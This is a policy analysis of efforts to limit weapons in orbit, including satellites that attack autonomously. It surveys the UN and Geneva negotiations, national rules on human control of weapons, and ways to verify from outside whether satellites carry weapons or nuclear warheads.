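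Other problems become smaller when an officer decides whether to attack. The officer can explain what they saw and why they thought it was an attack, and investigators can compare the explanation with the data. The officer could also have contacted B or called off the ramming. A legal review of the weapon would not become outdated whenever engineers retrained its software, because the decision to attack would not be part of the weapon.

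In wartime, whether an officer or software chose the target also affects criminal liability. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so if an officer chose the target, a prosecutor could examine what the officer knew about it. If software chose it, the prosecutor would have to show what a commander knew about the system when switching it on. Detailed records of the software's data, rules and changes would help establish this, but no space treaty requires the owner of an armed satellite to keep or disclose them.

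## What are governments negotiating now?

Governments are holding two sets of talks that could limit autonomous weapons in orbit, but neither had produced a binding rule by early December 2026. At the United Nations, delegates are discussing weapons in space, with little attention to whether a person or a computer decides to fire them. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons cover machines that choose their own targets, but delegates there are mostly thinking of drones and ground robots.

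| Proposal or forum | Status | What it would limit | Does it reach a satellite that attacks by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-Chinese draft treaty (2008, 2014) | No negotiations | All weapons in orbit, and force against satellites | Yes, if its owner built or converted it as a weapon |
| US-led test pledge (2022) | Voluntary; 37 states by the end of 2023 | Destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles | No |
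| US-Japanese Security Council resolution (2024) | Russia vetoed it | Nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons in orbit | Only if it carries one |
| UN working group on an arms race in space | Continues until 2028 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Continue until 2028 | Undecided | Probably, unless the word "lethal" excludes it |

### The Russian-Chinese draft treaty

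In 2008, Russia and China proposed a treaty against weapons in orbit to the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that decides by consensus and has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. They revised the draft in 2014. The revised draft would bar members from placing any weapon in outer space and from using or threatening force against one another's satellites. It defines a weapon as any object in space, or part of one, "produced or converted" to destroy, damage or disrupt things in space, in the air or on the ground.

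The draft treaty would ban far more than the Outer Space Treaty does. Golden Dome's interceptors would be illegal, and so would a jammer in orbit, because jamming disrupts a satellite. If the US account of Shiyan-33 is right, China's October test would have broken the treaty that China has promoted for 18 years. The draft would also ban an armed guard satellite, whether or not it chose its own targets.

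The United States' main objections are that the draft does not define a weapon in space comprehensively, leaves out many threats to satellites and has no robust way to check compliance, according to *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI.

The definition depends on an object's purpose, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a craft with a robotic arm is meant to repair satellites or attack them. Autonomy makes the problem worse because an operator could enable a repair craft to hunt satellites by sending it new software. The draft leaves unclear whether a software update counts as "converting" the craft, and outsiders would not notice the change.

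The main threats the draft leaves out are ground-based weapons. It would forbid members to hit each other's satellites with missiles launched from the Earth, but they could still build and stockpile such missiles and test them on their own satellites. The draft would have allowed every destructive direct-ascent test so far. Russia and China could keep their ground-launched weapons while the United States gave up its plans for orbital interceptors. But a ban on the missiles would be awkward for the United States too, because its ship-launched missile-defence interceptors can also hit satellites.

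The 2014 draft only mentions a possible later protocol on verification. Russia and China have argued that states could agree on the ban first and on how to verify it later. Each state would then have to give up weapons before knowing whether it could catch a rival cheating.

Negotiators could try to fix all three faults, but the United States has shown no interest in negotiating on this text. In November 2025, it and Israel were the only states to vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space, and Ukraine abstained. The United States objected to the resolution's mention of the draft treaty, which it called "a failure". It also plans to put interceptors in orbit, which gives it a reason to reject any ban of this kind, however well drafted. The treaty cannot take effect unless all five permanent members of the Security Council ratify it, so the United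 States can block it by not ratifying.

Russia has also promoted a political promise not to be the first to place weapons in space, which the General Assembly has endorsed in yearly resolutions since 2014. The promise lost much of its value when the United States said it had weapons in orbit, because any state that made the promise can now say another state was first. In August 2026 Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the newspaper of Russia's parliament, reported that Russia would bring new drafts on a space arms race to the General Assembly. By 21 October, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti, Russia was urging states to accept legal obligations not to place any weapons in space. The United States is unlikely to trust the offer, since its military says Russia tested an orbital weapon in 2020.

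### Rules for behaviour instead of weapons

In 2020 Britain began asking states which kinds of behaviour in space they found threatening, hoping that rules on behaviour would avoid the argument over what counts as a weapon. A rule against approaching another state's satellite without notice, for example, would apply equally to a repair craft and a weapon, and other states could see whether an operator followed it. It would also apply whether a person or software chose the manoeuvre, so it could limit autonomous satellites without inspections of their code.

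Such rules also need definitions, and Raju notes that "rendezvous" and "proximity operation", the usual terms for close approaches, have no formal ones. Consent to an approach is easier to establish. In September 2025, for example, a US satellite approached a British military communications satellite to inspect it, and both governments announced the manoeuvre as a joint success.

A UN committee approved the British plan for a working group in 2021 by 163 votes to 8, with nine abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and Payload quotes Russia's complaint that the text should have focused on "preventing an arms race in outer space". Behind this complaint is the serious objection that rules of behaviour let a state keep weapons in orbit as long as it operates them responsibly, and an opponent has to trust it to keep doing so in a war.

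The working group ended in 2023 without an agreed report, but support for the approach remained high. The United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts* records a vote of 166 to 8 for a follow-up text in 2024. China again voted against it.

Some of the governments that support rules of behaviour are now arming themselves. Until 2025, Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council that had not actively pursued anti-satellite weapons. Its defence review that year proposed investing in them, on the ground and in orbit. Raju also found that no US ally took a public position on Golden Dome in 2025, apart from a Canadian minister who said Canada should join. These developments make Russia's objection harder to dismiss, though they don't break any rule about behaviour.

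### The pledge against destructive tests

The clearest result of the behavioural approach is the United States' promise in April 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. In October it submitted a draft resolution to the General Assembly on behalf of a group including Brazil, Canada, Germany, Japan, Liberia and New Zealand, according to United Nations records. The Assembly adopted the resolution in December by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained.

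By the end of 2023, 37 states, including all 27 members of the European Union, had pledged not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. Only one of the four states that have carried out such tests, the United States, had made the pledge. Most of the other 36 had never planned to conduct one. The pledge still has some value as a norm, because other states can easily detect a violation.

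Russia and China objected that the resolution did not stop anyone from developing or possessing the missiles and did not cover weapons in orbit. The United States makes nearly the opposite complaint about their draft treaty. Each side proposes limits on the weapons that worry it most, but not on the ones it prefers for itself.

The pledge does not bind later US presidents, and it is unclear how firmly the Trump administration supports it. The weapons tests in space that Air Force Secretary Meink confirmed in December 2026 did not necessarily break it, because it covers only missiles launched from Earth that destroy their target. It also does not cover a satellite that rams another, with or without human approval.

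### The veto in the Security Council

In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. More than 60 states co-sponsored the text. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it, according to UN Geneva (2024).

The resolution went beyond the Outer Space Treaty in one respect, by calling on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. That provision would have applied to the work US officials suspect Russia of doing with Kosmos 2553. Russia called the resolution one-sided and wanted it to cover all weapons in space.

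A month later Russia put forward its own draft. It received seven of the nine votes it needed, according to Global Issues' *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer space fails in Security Council* (2024). Russia, China, Algeria, Ecuador, Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone voted for it. The United States, Britain, France, Japan, Malta, Slovenia and South Korea voted against, and Switzerland abstained. Each side could then accuse the other of voting to keep weapons in space possible.

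### The UN working group

The current UN working group is an attempt to end this contest between two approaches. In 2024 the General Assembly was about to have two groups, one for responsible behaviour and one for a binding treaty. Brazil and Egypt led a successful proposal to merge them into one, which would discuss both subjects until 2028 and decide by consensus.

*Open in Name Only* (West, 2025) describes how the first session, in April 2025, was supposed to take diplomats beyond the dispute. Instead they spent the week on procedure. They could not agree on an agenda or on whether outside organisations could attend, and they held part of the session behind closed doors. Raju reports that Russia kept raising procedural objections while many other states wanted to start discussing substance.

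In July 2025 the group agreed on an agenda and on admitting outside organisations to which no state objects. In a joint article, the Secure World Foundation and Jessica West of the Canadian research group Project Ploughshares called this "cautious progress" and criticised the silence on key threats.

The discussion was more specific when the group met again in July 2026. Many delegations supported sharing more information about activities in space. Several wanted to protect satellites that provide essential civilian services or support humanitarian work, possibly by designating them critical infrastructure that states should not attack. The Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) suggested that states could do this through the UN register of space objects, which already accepts voluntary details about a satellite's function.

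A list like that could be useful for autonomous weapons, because software can check whether a satellite is on it much more reliably than it can judge what the satellite does. But many satellites serve both civilian and military users. A government could list a satellite that also guides its missiles, and an enemy would then ignore the entry, or the whole list.

The foundation also proposed that states give notice of manoeuvres and close approaches where possible, and promise not to approach other states' satellites without consent. Giving notice is difficult if software picks a manoeuvre minutes beforehand. Operators can share such plans automatically, as SpaceX does, but an armed force will not want to tell an attacker which way its satellite is about to dodge. The promise not to approach without consent is easier to keep when software is in control, because programmers can write a minimum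 distance into the controller. If Russia had made this promise, Kosmos 2612's approach to ICEYE-X36 would have broken it.

The group ended its second year in Geneva in early December 2026. Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense report, says the process arguably achieved very little. West told Breaking Defense that the opposing sides seemed to live in two different worlds. The group has two years left, but any one state can block its conclusions.

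### How the main players explain their positions

The United States presents its weapons as a response to other countries. In 2018 it told the UN that Russia and China had already turned space into a "warfighting domain" while promoting a treaty against weapons there, and that this made their peace efforts "hollow and hypocritical". Meink argued much the same in December 2026, calling further restraint irresponsible. The United States has also rejected voluntary measures. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on transparency and confidence-building in space by 173 votes to 3, with Israel, Ukraine and the United States against, according to United Nations records.

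China says it opposes any weapons in space and wants the UN to be the main forum. The day after Meink's disclosure in September, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, urged the United States to "stop expanding military build-up in outer space". *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the Chinese analyst Song Zhongping told the state-backed Global Times that other countries "may be forced to respond". But China had launched Shiyan-33 more than five months before the disclosure, so if the satellite carried a weapon, it was not a response to the disclosure.

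In its November 2025 arms control white paper, China also objects to the use of commercial space activities to intervene in other countries' conflicts, which Raju reads as a likely reference to SpaceX's support for Ukraine. A treaty limited to weapons would not address this objection, because a Starlink satellite that relays targeting data is not a weapon under the draft treaty's definition.

Russia has long said that the United States and its allies rejected a ban on weapons in space because they planned to put some there. Meink's disclosure makes that charge more convincing. Maria Zakharova, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that Washington was ready to ignore the "catastrophic consequences for humanity" of a conflict in orbit, according to Xinhua's *U.S. faces global criticism after deploying weapons in space* (2026). Russia also links space weapons to nuclear arms. A Russian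 official said in January 2025 that Golden Dome would end any prospect of reducing long-range nuclear weapons.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, wants a binding treaty and sees voluntary measures as a complement to it. Its members have more room to compromise than the three main rivals. Brazil supported the US resolution against missile tests in 2022 and then helped create a working group that could also discuss the treaty Russia and China want.

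None of these positions covers automation in much detail. The space powers argue over which weapons to allow in orbit and how satellites should operate, and have left human control to the other set of talks.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The convention has 128 members and restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of 2026. Before the decisive conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting these negotiations.

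The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. A group of government experts is to draft the text and report back that year.

Russia did the most to prevent a stronger outcome. According to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), it objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates had to meet informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and voluntary parts. In the last hours, supporters of a treaty softened their demands because they feared getting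 nothing.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the experts must now draft a text by a set date, but every member has to accept it, including the states that least want one.

Support is much broader in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports similar support. The Assembly could start treaty negotiations without Russia's consent, but it cannot make Russia or the United States join. Their absence would matter more for orbital weapons than for drones, because so few states can build orbital weapons.

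### Would the rules cover a satellite that attacks a satellite?

By 2025 the experts in Geneva were working with a description of an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. The description is not limited to land, sea or air, so it would cover a guard satellite that classified an approaching spacecraft as hostile and rammed it. It would also cover an interceptor that fired by itself while a person watched, unless states decided that the power to stop it counts as intervention.

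The word "lethal" is a bigger obstacle, because the Geneva mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons and destroying an uncrewed satellite kills nobody directly. The word could refer to what a weapon can do, so that a projectile able to destroy a space station would qualify even when aimed at an uncrewed satellite. A state wanting to keep its guard satellites out of the rules would argue for the narrower reading. Negotiators could remove the doubt by dropping the word or mentioning attacks on objects.

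The rules under negotiation would probably not cover automatic jamming, because many states do not regard a jammer as a weapon. A satellite could then choose which signals to jam without human approval.

The convention also applies only in armed conflict. A guard satellite that misreads an approach would most likely do so in peacetime, and its response could start a conflict. Rules that govern only wartime attacks might apply too late to prevent this. Rules on how to design and test a weapon could help, because a state has to follow them before it switches the weapon on.

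### National policies on human control

While the talks continue, national policy determines how much a weapon may do by itself. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must normally review such a weapon before development and again before the armed forces use it, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

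Those definitions are broad enough to cover a satellite, but the exemptions could also apply to one. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects do not need the senior review, so a satellite that chose its own jamming targets might not need it. Another exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects. The directive does not specify whether a spacecraft counts as a vehicle. If it does, the Pentagon could field a guard satellite without the senior review as long as an operator supervised it, although the ordinary legal and testing requirements would still apply.

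China supports a ban on some autonomous weapons but defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it described unacceptable systems as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their task, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must meet all five conditions to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that a military might want. For example, it would allow a guard satellite to attack without human approval as long as the satellite could be switched off.

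Russia says existing law is enough and opposes new binding rules. It accepts that people must keep control of weapons, but would leave each state to decide how. It has also proposed a definition of autonomous weapons that excludes munitions. Under it, a projectile that found its own target after launch would not count, though the satellite that launched it might.

### Voluntary declarations on military AI

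Several voluntary declarations apply to military AI in general, so they could cover satellites without mentioning them. The best known is a US-led declaration from 2023, which 58 states, not including Russia or China, had endorsed by late 2024. The declaration calls for clearly defined uses, thorough testing, trained operators and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Switching off a satellite is hard to guarantee because it may be out of contact.

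Support for such statements has declined. In September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul, but China did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

The United States and China have nevertheless agreed on one narrow principle. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover the software on missile-warning satellites, which may supply much of the information for that decision, or weapons that could blind those satellites.

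## What can be verified from outside a satellite?

Outsiders can usually check where a satellite goes, how close it comes to others and whether it breaks up, but rarely what it carries or what it is for. Nuclear warheads may be an exception, because a detector a few kilometres away could pick up the neutrons they emit through a satellite's walls. Two physicists have worked out how to do this, but so far only in simulations.

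### Terms, technology and trust

US diplomats have long argued that nobody can verify a treaty on space weapons. In a 2024 study for The Aerospace Corporation, Michael Gleason replied that the answer depends on what the treaty limits, what the available technology can detect and how much the parties trust each other. Trust here means only a state's willingness to let a rival inspect its weapons and facilities.

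If a state's own sensors can detect every important violation from a distance, it needs little trust in the other parties. Otherwise the parties have to admit inspectors or agree on a narrower ban. Negotiators of the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests chose a narrower ban. The United States and Britain had wanted 20 inspections a year to tell underground tests from earthquakes, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. Once the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed leaving out underground tests, the final talks took ten days. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, both sides let inspectors into their bases because satellites could not reliably track missiles on trucks.

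US policy requires verification to be "effective", meaning that it reveals in good time any violation that could change the strategic balance. This standard is manageable for a treaty on hundreds of missiles, because a few hidden ones make little difference. It is much harder to meet for nuclear weapons in orbit, because just one could disable a large share of the satellites in low orbit.

Better sensors may not be enough to produce a treaty, because governments sometimes use verification as an excuse to reject one. The Reagan administration said in the 1980s that a ban on anti-satellite weapons would be impossible to verify. According to Gleason, it rejected a ban mainly because one might also have covered the missile interceptors it wanted to put in orbit. The United States is again planning such interceptors.

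### What tracking shows and misses

Space surveillance uses radars, telescopes and other satellites to track objects in orbit and identify them. Repeated measurements of an object's position give its orbit, which can be used to predict where it will be. If the object then appears somewhere else, it has manoeuvred, and the difference between the predicted and observed positions shows roughly when it did so and how large the manoeuvre was.

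| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit and manoeuvres | Where a satellite goes, how much it changes speed, what it approaches | Why it does so |
| A new object beside a satellite | The satellite released something | Whether this is a small satellite, a discarded cover or a weapon |
| Many new objects | Something broke up | Sometimes whether the cause was an attack or an accident |
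| Photographs from another satellite | Shape, size, solar panels, thrusters | What is inside |
| Neutrons (simulated only) | Heavy metals or nuclear material | Any weapon without them |

Even firing a weapon can look like a routine manoeuvre. Suppose a 1,000 kg satellite at 550 km fires a 20 kg projectile forwards at 50 m/s. The recoil slows the satellite by about 1 m/s, which lowers its average altitude by about 1.8 km. A good radar would easily detect the drop, but a short thruster burn would have the same effect. If the projectile drifted clear before lighting its own rocket, the satellite would barely recoil. A projectile aimed at a missile might also fall back to Earth within minutes, before any radar had it in view.

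Gleason is more hopeful. US officials said in 2020 that they had identified Russian weapons in orbit, which suggests that they can tell some weapons from ordinary satellites. But the officials also said that Russia had already fired projectiles from such satellites twice, and a weapon is much easier to recognise after it has been tested.

Gleason also recommends looking beyond a satellite's physical features to how its owner developed and uses it, and how quickly it could change from civilian to military use. Software could help by learning a satellite's normal behavior and alerting analysts to anything unusual, but analysts would still have to interpret the alerts. For example, Integrity Flash could reconstruct how the two Chinese satellites came to fly in formation in November 2026, but had to infer the purpose.

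### What photographs of Shiyan-33 revealed

In the 1980s Canada studied but never built a system called PAXSAT, in which inspection satellites would have photographed other satellites to check a ban on weapons in space. The researchers assumed that much of a satellite's function would be visible from outside. A laser weapon, for example, would probably need a large mirror.

The US company Vantor now uses its satellites to photograph other satellites commercially. On 23 August and 10 November, they photographed Shiyan-33, the Chinese satellite that US officials say fired a weapon in October 2026. According to Trevithick, they took the pictures from 48 to 51 km away. At that distance, a camera that can pick out 30 cm details on the ground from 500 km could pick out details of about 3 cm.

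*US admiral says ‘the veil on space-based weapons has been removed’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Vantor has 34 images from different angles, which show a triangular spacecraft with steerable thrusters. It measures about 10 metres between the tips of its two solar panels, and each panel is about 2.5 by 3.5 metres. If the cells convert 30% of sunlight into electricity, the panels produce about 7 kW in full sun. That is enough for a powerful radar, electric thrusters or many other things, so observers cannot infer the satellite's job from its power supply. Vantor has not identified the purpose of the ribs along one side.

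The photographs do not show a weapon. Trevithick found no clear sign of a launcher, though a space interceptor can look like a small spacecraft rather than a missile. Vantor thinks a ring at one end of the satellite is a launch adapter, to which something could have been attached. No object is readily visible on the ring in the August pictures. If one were, and it was missing from the November pictures, the change would be strong evidence.

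Public tracking data has the same weakness. Shiyan-33's path fits the reported launch from Taiyuan, but that does not show the satellite fired anything. The main evidence that it did is still statements by US officials, and news reports of those statements conflict. According to a CNN headline quoted in Political Wire's *New Images Highlight China’s Rapid Space Advances* (2026), a US admiral said the weapon intercepted a missile, but the remarks Altman quotes do not mention a hit. Stanciuc notes that some experts want more evidence that the test happened at all.

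Vantor released the pictures to promote Space Sentry, software that tracks satellites and flags unusual behaviour. This is no reason to think the pictures are false, but a treaty that relied on commercial images would need suppliers that China and Russia also accepted, and rules on who decides what to photograph and publish.

Photographs are more useful when a spacecraft is open. *A US Satellite Caught China's Top-Secret Spaceplane on Camera* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Vantor had also photographed China's secret spaceplane. Vantor later published views into the spaceplane's payload bay. An owner who wanted to hide a weapon would keep the doors closed whenever a camera was due to pass.

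### Detecting a warhead from 4 km away

US officials suspect the Russian satellite Kosmos 2553 of testing parts for a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. It has orbited at about 2,000 km since February 2022, in a region of intense natural radiation. The MIT physicist Areg Danagoulian proposes using that radiation to check whether a satellite in such an orbit carries a warhead.

The radiation begins with cosmic rays, which hit the upper atmosphere and knock out neutrons. A few of these neutrons fly outwards and decay into protons and electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field traps. The most energetic protons are concentrated about 1,800 to 3,700 km above the magnetic equator. When one of them hits a heavy nucleus such as uranium, it knocks out neutrons, a process called spallation. In a thick block of uranium, a proton with an energy of one billion electronvolts releases about 44 neutrons, while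 the aluminium and plastic in an ordinary satellite release very few. A thermonuclear weapon with a uranium casing would therefore emit far more neutrons than its surroundings.

The proposed detector would fit in a 9U CubeSat, a small satellite with the volume of nine 10 cm cubes. The detector's two plastic layers, each 30 cm square and set 10 cm apart, flash when a neutron hits them. The position and timing of the flashes show whether the neutron came from the suspect satellite or from the atmosphere below. Thin sheets of diamond detect protons and electrons so that the electronics can filter them out.

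The average number of neutrons that the detector counts is

$$N=\frac{S\,t\,A}{4\pi d^2}\times\epsilon\times q$$

*S* is the number of neutrons that the weapon emits per hour, about 1.52 × 10<sup>10</sup>, and *t* is the observation time in hours. *A* is the detector's area, 0.09 square metres, and *d* is the distance in metres. Dividing *A* by 4π*d*<sup>2</sup>, the area of a sphere with radius *d*, gives the share of the neutrons that reach the detector. Of these, the detector recognises a share ε of 0.0054, and it is ready to record them for a fraction *q* of the time, 0.77. At a distance of 4 km, 7.2 days of observation give

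$$N=\frac{1.52\times10^{10}\times172.8\times0.09}{4\pi\times4000^2}\times0.0054\times0.77\approx4.9$$

In those 7.2 days the weapon emits about 2.6 trillion neutrons. About 1,170 reach the detector, which counts about five of them. The chance of counting at least one is 1 − *e*<sup>−4.9</sup>, or about 99%.

Danagoulian would treat a single neutron as a detection, with a risk of at most 1.1% that it came from the atmosphere. That is weak evidence for accusing a nuclear power of breaking a treaty. If inspectors required three neutrons, the risk of a false alarm from atmospheric neutrons would fall below one in a million, but the chance of detecting a real weapon would fall to about 87%.

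The time needed grows with the square of the distance, so at 10 km one CubeSat would take about 45 days. Ten CubeSats at 4 km would need less than a day. The formula counts neutrons from the whole orbit, but in the main arrangement the inspector is directly below the suspect at only one of the two points in each orbit where the protons are most intense. A single inspector might therefore need up to twice as long. An inspector that followed the suspect along the same path would avoid this delay.

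An owner could also hide the weapon behind plastic. A 20 cm layer of polyethylene would let through only 3.4% of the detectable neutrons, so the same CubeSat would need about seven months to detect the weapon. A detector of 1.6 by 1.7 metres could still detect it in a week. The plastic would also trap the heat that the warhead constantly gives off, which might make the warhead less reliable after years in orbit.

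All these figures come from simulations and from assumptions about weapons whose real design is secret. The method also depends on the proton belt, and at Starlink's altitude of 550 km there are far too few energetic protons for it to work in the same way.

Measuring neutrons from Kosmos 2553 would not be conclusive either way. If the satellite is testing electronics or other parts without uranium, it would emit few neutrons, and the US suspicion could still be right. A dummy warhead made of depleted uranium, or a lot of lead or tungsten, would emit neutrons without being a weapon.

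### Searching a whole constellation

The physicist Patrick Huber proposes that inspectors bring their own radiation source so that they can search lower orbits. A laser pulse accelerates electrons to nearly one billion electronvolts within about 10 cm. A second pulse collides with the electrons, producing a narrow beam of photons with energies of up to about 16 million electronvolts. These photons split uranium and plutonium nuclei, which release neutrons.

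The beam must be narrow. Normally the beam spreads out on its way to the target and the neutrons spread out on their way back, so doubling the distance cuts the signal to a sixteenth. Huber's beam is still no wider than the body of a Starlink satellite after 4.4 km, so up to that distance only the spreading of the returning neutrons weakens the signal, and doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter.

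An ordinary satellite also emits some neutrons under the beam, nearly all of them fast. In a warhead, the explosive around the nuclear material slows many of them down, so slow neutrons are the warning sign. After a suspicious reading, an inspector would return to within about 550 metres and measure gamma rays. Neutrons in a warhead keep splitting nuclei, which produces gamma rays for about a thousandth of a second after each pulse, but in a block of depleted uranium the gamma rays practically stop within a hundred-thousandth of a second. The second visit can therefore expose a depleted uranium dummy that would fool Danagoulian's detector.

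Huber simulated a search for warheads among the 7,852 Starlink satellites in stable orbits in March 2026. The search had a five-year limit, and each inspection had a 90% chance of recognising a warhead.

| Type of inspector | Encounter | Maximum range | Fleet for all 7,852 satellites | Fleet for a random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-orbiting | Joins the target's orbit and fires for about six minutes | 1.8 km | 69 | About 17 |
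| Steered fly-by | Arranges a pass that lasts less than a second | 0.7 km | Not calculated | 1, plus 1 co-orbiting |
| Passive fly-by | Waits for satellites to cross its path | 2.9 km | 4, plus 16 co-orbiting | Not calculated |

A co-orbiting inspector saves fuel by letting its orbital plane drift into line with the next target's. Half of the 69 inspectors would inspect at least 141 satellites each. A fly-by inspector can check far more satellites, but it passes them at about 9 km/s, so it needs a laser that fires 10 or 100 times as often and a detector ten times as large.

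The beam would do little harm, because each satellite would receive at most about 1% of the radiation it gets from space in five years. About eight of the 7,852 satellites would trigger a false alarm and need a second visit.

Nobody has built a suitable laser for use in space. Laboratories have reached the necessary electron energy and the necessary charge separately, but not together and not a thousand times a second. Huber suggests starting with a weaker inspector about the size of a Starlink satellite, which could compensate by staying near each target for up to an hour.

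Speed may be a bigger problem than the laser. The 69 inspectors would take 673 days to check half the satellites and 1,538 days to check 90%. The simulated constellation never changes, while SpaceX constantly retires satellites and launches new ones. A state that hid a warhead on a replacement satellite might have years to use it before an inspector arrived. Such a search might discourage a state from keeping warheads in orbit permanently, but it would give little warning of one launched shortly before a war.

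### What a 10% sample can catch

Inspectors can save effort by checking satellites at random. Suppose they examine a tenth of the constellation, so that each satellite has a chance *f* of 0.1 of being in the sample. If it carries a warhead, they recognise it with a probability κ of 0.9. The chance of catching any particular warhead is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance of missing it is 0.91. If a state has hidden *D* warheads on different satellites, inspectors catch at least one with a probability of

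$$P=1-(1-\kappa f)^D=1-(1-0.09)^5=1-0.624\approx0.376$$

for five warheads. Huber gives this as 37%. For ten warheads the chance is 61%, and for twenty it is 85%. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one of five, inspectors would have to check about 41% of the constellation.

Huber argues that a 37% risk of exposure may be enough to deter a state from cheating. This is plausible if the state needs five warheads, but a state that wants only one, to threaten thousands of satellites at once, runs a risk of only 9%. Sampling works best against large violations, but here even a small one is dangerous. Checking every satellite would raise the chance of catching a single warhead to 90%.

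The calculation also assumes that the cheater cannot remove a warhead from the sample. Inspectors would have to announce their targets in advance, often by many days, so that the chosen satellites could hold their orbits. In that time, the owner of a satellite carrying a warhead could send it into the atmosphere. This would look suspicious with one satellite, but the owner of a large constellation retires satellites regularly. A treaty would have to forbid moving a satellite once inspectors had selected it.

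### Would states let an inspector come close?

A satellite can defeat Huber's inspection by moving away, and ordinary collision-avoidance software might move it even if nobody intends to cheat. The owner would have to consent to each inspection and adjust the software for it. Huber therefore lists what a treaty must settle: how many inspections to allow each year, how to choose satellites, how close an inspector may come, when it must break off, how much radiation it may use and when it may return to inspect again.

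Danagoulian's CubeSat sends out no beam, so it could in principle observe a satellite without permission. He chose a distance of 4 km because satellites had already come that close without causing a serious political crisis. For example, a Russian satellite passed 4 km from a commercial communications satellite in 2022, and US satellites came within 10 km of five Russian ones between 2016 and 2018. But the satellites being approached were not suspected of carrying nuclear weapons, and an owner with something to hide would have more reason to object or move its satellite.

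Huber thinks negotiators should set distances between satellites by the actual risk of collision, not by what feels politically acceptable. If an inspector satellite's position relative to its target is known to within 20 metres, the chance of hitting the target at a planned distance of 200 metres is practically zero. The calculation is right, but it addresses only accidents, and an attacker also needs the precise control that makes accidents less likely. When Kosmos 2612 came within about 500 metres of ICEYE-X36 in October 2026, a US official complained about weapons operations.

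An inspector would also have most of the abilities of a co-orbital weapon. Each of Huber's co-orbiting craft carries enough propellant to change its speed by a total of 5 km/s, and many could visit more than a hundred satellites. With different software, the craft could ram some of those satellites. The beam would cause suspicion too, because in the 1980s the United States studied particle beams for telling warheads from decoys, and those beams could have disabled a satellite within seconds. Huber's beam is far too weak to do that, but other states would want to check. He expects that they would have to inspect the craft on the ground before launch.

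States could reduce the suspicion by giving the craft to an international organisation, as they did with inspections of civilian nuclear material. Gleason suggests this for treaties between parties that distrust each other, though they would first have to agree on who pays for the organisation and who controls it. Control of a fleet of manoeuvrable spacecraft would include steering them.

Neutron detectors raise fewer secrecy concerns than cameras, because a neutron count reveals very little about an ordinary satellite's equipment. But Danagoulian mentions that his detector might also use the belt's protons to image a satellite's interior, like an X-ray machine. The owner of a spy satellite would be unlikely to accept that. Inspectors could record only whether the neutron count exceeds an agreed limit and discard all other data, but the owner would need a way to check that they did.

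### Inspection before launch

Inspecting satellites on the ground is technically much easier. The model warheads in Huber's study each contain 4 kg of plutonium, of which nearly 5% is plutonium-240. This isotope emits about a thousand neutrons per gram every second, even without a beam or a proton belt, so each warhead would emit roughly 190,000 a second. About 340 a second would reach a detector the size of Danagoulian's placed 2 metres away. The detector would receive as many neutrons in less than four seconds as it would in a week at 4 km in orbit. A weapon made only of uranium emits far fewer neutrons, so inspectors would also need a beam or an X-ray machine.

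One visit to a launch site can also cover many satellites. The rocket that launched part of the US Transport Layer in July 2026 carried 21. At that rate, 374 inspections would cover as many satellites as Huber's entire search, and would take place before a weapon could reach orbit. After each inspection, inspectors would have to seal the satellites or stay with them until launch to make sure nobody added anything.

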